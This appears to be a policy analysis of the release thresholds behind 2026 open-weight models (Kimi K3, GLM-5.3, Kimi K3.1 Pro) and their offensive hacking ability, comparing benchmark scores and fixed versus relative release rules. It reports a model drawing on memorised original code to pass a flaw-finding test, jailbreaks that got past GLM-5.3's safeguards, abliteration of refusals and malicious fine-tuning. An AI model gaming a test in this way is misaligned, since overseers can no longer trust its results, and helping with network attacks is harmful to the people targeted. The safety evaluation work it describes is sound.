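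The network test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with its software supply chain and finally copy out the company's data. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The later steps are longer and more specialised, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

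A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms and contains a route that its designers put there on purpose. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

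Moonshot published the weights anyway, so in July it was willing to release a model that could sometimes take over an undefended network and would try to if asked. It had set its deadline before it saw the results and may have doubted them, but it could have postponed the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 a month later.

The security firm Irregular found further signs of K3's skill at cyberattacks in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks with many dependent stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. K3 solved none of a harder set of tasks that involve finding flaws in real software. Irregular ran K3 on its own machines, which suggests that it most likely had the published weights and so that its results came too late to show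 what level of skill Moonshot had accepted in July. The results were presumably available before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November.

### What Z.ai accepted with GLM-5.3

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published it, and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, and that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

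CAISI's results can't show what Z.ai knowingly accepted in June, and SaferAI's probably can't either, but Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August, two weeks before the weights were due. It reported 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and claimed the best result of any model on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code, at 84.5 per cent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably make attacks much worse. Z.ai still published the weights, so its threshold was at least 54.4 on ExploitBench, well above the 32 that Moonshot accepted in July.

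Z.ai's two-week delay suggests a second, lower threshold, at which the company takes extra precautions before publishing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4 per cent, with no known delay for safety. If Z.ai knew roughly how capable GLM-5.2 was, this threshold lies between 24.4 and 54.4 per cent.

Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, fits this pattern less neatly. Z.ai published it at about the same time as it was delaying the larger model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Flash combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Exploiting known flaws is easier than discovering new ones, but many computers run outdated software.

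Outsiders tested the full GLM-5.3 after Z.ai had released the weights. Anthropic found that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by this test, Z.ai had given everyone roughly the same ability to build exploits that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders about five months earlier.

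Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open models look risky, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular reported that the model completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once and refused none. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

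Some tests may overstate what GLM-5.3 can do with unfamiliar software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code. It could compare the altered program with the original, which wouldn't be possible if an attacker used it on a private program.

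The tests support hardly any bound on the release threshold for biology. The main independent result is SaferAI's finding on GLM-5.2, which probably came after that model's release. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* prints a table, apparently from Moonshot, in which K3.1 Pro scores 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, and three leading closed models score between 78.9 and 81.9. Chinese open models may therefore have caught up further in biology than in hacking, but general skill in biology doesn't mean that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

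### Moonshot's own exploit test

Moonshot published more about the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro than the other Chinese labs did about that of their own models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes Moonshot's internal test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

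| Model | Weights | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | open | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | open | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | unpublished | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the five percentages, which all exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, though 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were 21, removing the hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score by two tasks. Repeating the test could eliminate that gap or double it. The large jump from K3 is much less likely to be due to chance.

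K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, which makes the July assessment less reassuring. In that assessment, the institutes found that K3 never achieved this in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the finding as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. The hints may have helped K3 on Moonshot's test, and Chrome is unusually well protected. Even so, K3 could already build complete exploits when Moonshot published it, although Moonshot may not have run this test by then.

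K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks as K3, even after the removals. Moonshot could still say that it had kept to its aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, because the best closed models remained ahead. IT之家's table has no closed-model scores for the internal test, but it does have two other tests of exploit writing:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
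|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

Hacktron's *php2shell*, a single test by a security company, also found K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash well behind two closed models.

Moonshot probably didn't need the removals to satisfy its rule. It has not given an ExploitBench score for the version trained without the removals, but that version would have had to score more than 25 points higher than the released one just to match Astra. On the internal test, the two versions differed by 9.5 points. Moonshot may have made the removals because it wanted a safety margin, privately used a stricter rule than the one it announced, or was under official pressure.

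Moonshot's unpublished version is the closest thing to an upper bound on any of these labs' release thresholds. It scored 90.5 per cent. Moonshot cited hacking risk and published a version that scored 81.0 per cent. If Moonshot would have refused to publish the stronger version, its threshold on this test is between those scores. But it may have trained that version only for comparison, and it never called 90.5 per cent unacceptable.

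DeepSeek's score also fits an unstated rule against exceeding what people can already download. V4.1-Flash was already open, and its 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test falls between the scores of the two versions of K3.1 Pro. The removals meant that Moonshot released the second-best open model on that test instead of the best. Moonshot can hardly have aimed for that particular score, though, because IT之家 gives the DeepSeek model's full name as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, which suggests a version from 17 October, six days before Moonshot's launch.

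Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. This raised the known lower bound on Moonshot's release threshold from an ExploitBench score of 32 in July to 74.7. DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, but that does not justify a higher bound for DeepSeek, because it is unclear what DeepSeek knew about its model's hacking ability when it published the weights.

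### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold stays at one level of danger whatever other labs do, while a relative threshold depends on what other models can do. The table shows how one fixed rule and two relative ones apply to three open releases. The 50 per cent limit is made up for the example.

| Release | ExploitBench | Fixed: below 50% | Relative: no better than the best closed model | Relative: no better than the best open model |
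|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July | 32% | allowed | allowed | blocked, GLM-5.2 had 24% |
| GLM-5.3, August | 54.4% | blocked | allowed | blocked, K3 had 32% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 74.7% | blocked | allowed | unclear |

K3.1 Pro scores higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench but lower than V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, so the last rule gives different answers depending on which test the lab uses.

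The rule tied to closed models, which is how Moonshot worded its aim, allows everything. It also became much looser within three months. In August, Claude Mythos 5 was the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison, with 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench. By late October, Astra had 100 per cent. No model can score higher, so a lab that measured the frontier by ExploitBench alone could now publish any model. The rule would restrict releases only if the lab used a harder test, such as ExploitGym.

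According to Maier, Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This can be roughly checked against the July assessment, which came out exactly three months before the launch. The strongest US models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench then, and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7. The 1.5-point gap supports the claim but is too small to mean much, particularly as different organisations ran the tests.

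A rule that labs openly release only models at least three months behind closed ones would rarely stop a Chinese lab. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3, and Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated six to seven months for open-weight models. Labs that published their best work as soon as it was ready would have met the three-month condition each time.

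The argument for a relative threshold is that only the risk a model adds to what is already available should count. If attackers can already download V4.1-Flash, withholding a slightly weaker model hinders them almost not at all, while defenders and ordinary users lose access to it. K3.1 Pro is also harder to run than most models, since its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. An attacker who wanted an open model for hacking would have had little reason to choose it over DeepSeek's.

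Moonshot also says that hacking ability should spread gradually. In its view, defenders get closed models first and use them to find and fix flaws, so there is less left to attack by the time an open model catches up. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview for a similar reason, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Whether a head start of a few months is long enough depends on how fast organisations install the fixes, and many are slow.

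This reasoning supports comparing a model with other open models much better than comparing it with closed ones, because most attackers can't use a closed model's full ability. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, but the public versions have them on. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison comes from a competitor testing its own product, so the true difference may be smaller.

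Comparing a model only with other open ones has its own weakness, because small increases add up. Ten releases that each add five points raise the best open score from 30 per cent to 80. And once one lab releases a model that scores much higher, the rule allows every other lab to match it. On Moonshot's test, the best open score went from 33.3 per cent with K3 to 57.1 with GLM-5.3 and 85.7 with V4.1-Flash, all within about three months. A lab that followed even the strictest relative rule throughout could by the end have published a model far more dangerous than any it could have released in July.

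Only a fixed threshold can make a lab withhold a model when its rivals are publishing similar ones. The main objection is that the lab then loses users and attention while attackers download a rival's model. A fixed test score can also become outdated, because the ability to exploit today's software flaws will matter less once most computers are patched. A lab would do better to fix the amount of harm it will accept and revise the corresponding test score.

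A lab can combine the two kinds of threshold by asking first whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms and then how much it adds to what people can already download. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Other people can train an open model to be more dangerous after its release, so a lab that tests only the finished model may underestimate the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to account for this by training a version of gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible before releasing the original, a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning.

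For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the modified versions with other models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the tests had to answer:

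- Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking? High is a fixed level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified versions stayed below it.
- Would publishing the model significantly advance what open models could do in biology? On most of the tests, OpenAI found another open model that already scored about as well or better.

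Wallace and colleagues report that the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. They say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's release therefore gives a more informative lower bound than any of the Chinese ones, because the company published gpt-oss knowing roughly what a skilled attacker could make it do. The first question also suggests an upper bound, since a result of High would presumably have counted against publication, although OpenAI did not commit in the model card to withholding the model in that case. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a determined attacker with better data or later techniques might get further than its researchers did.

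No Chinese lab seems to have published a test like this. Tencent tested the finished Hy4, and Z.ai reported scores for the unmodified GLM-5.3. Anthropic later used abliteration to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. But abliteration, unlike malicious fine-tuning, adds no new skills.

Moonshot's comparison comes closest, but it measures the effect of leaving out hacking material, not how easily someone else could add it back. An attacker with similar material and enough computing power might bring K3.1 Pro close to the unpublished version's 90.5 per cent. Training it only on hacking material might take it higher. If Moonshot expected this when it published the weights, it accepted more danger than the 81.0 per cent indicates.

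Moonshot is better placed than anyone else to find out how much training would undo the removals, because it has the removed material, the test and the hardware. It could fine-tune the released model on small amounts of that material and measure how quickly the score climbs. If a few hundred examples undid the removals, the removals would protect against casual misuse but not against a competent team. If it took nearly as much training as Moonshot had originally used, they would be a substantial barrier even to well-funded attackers.
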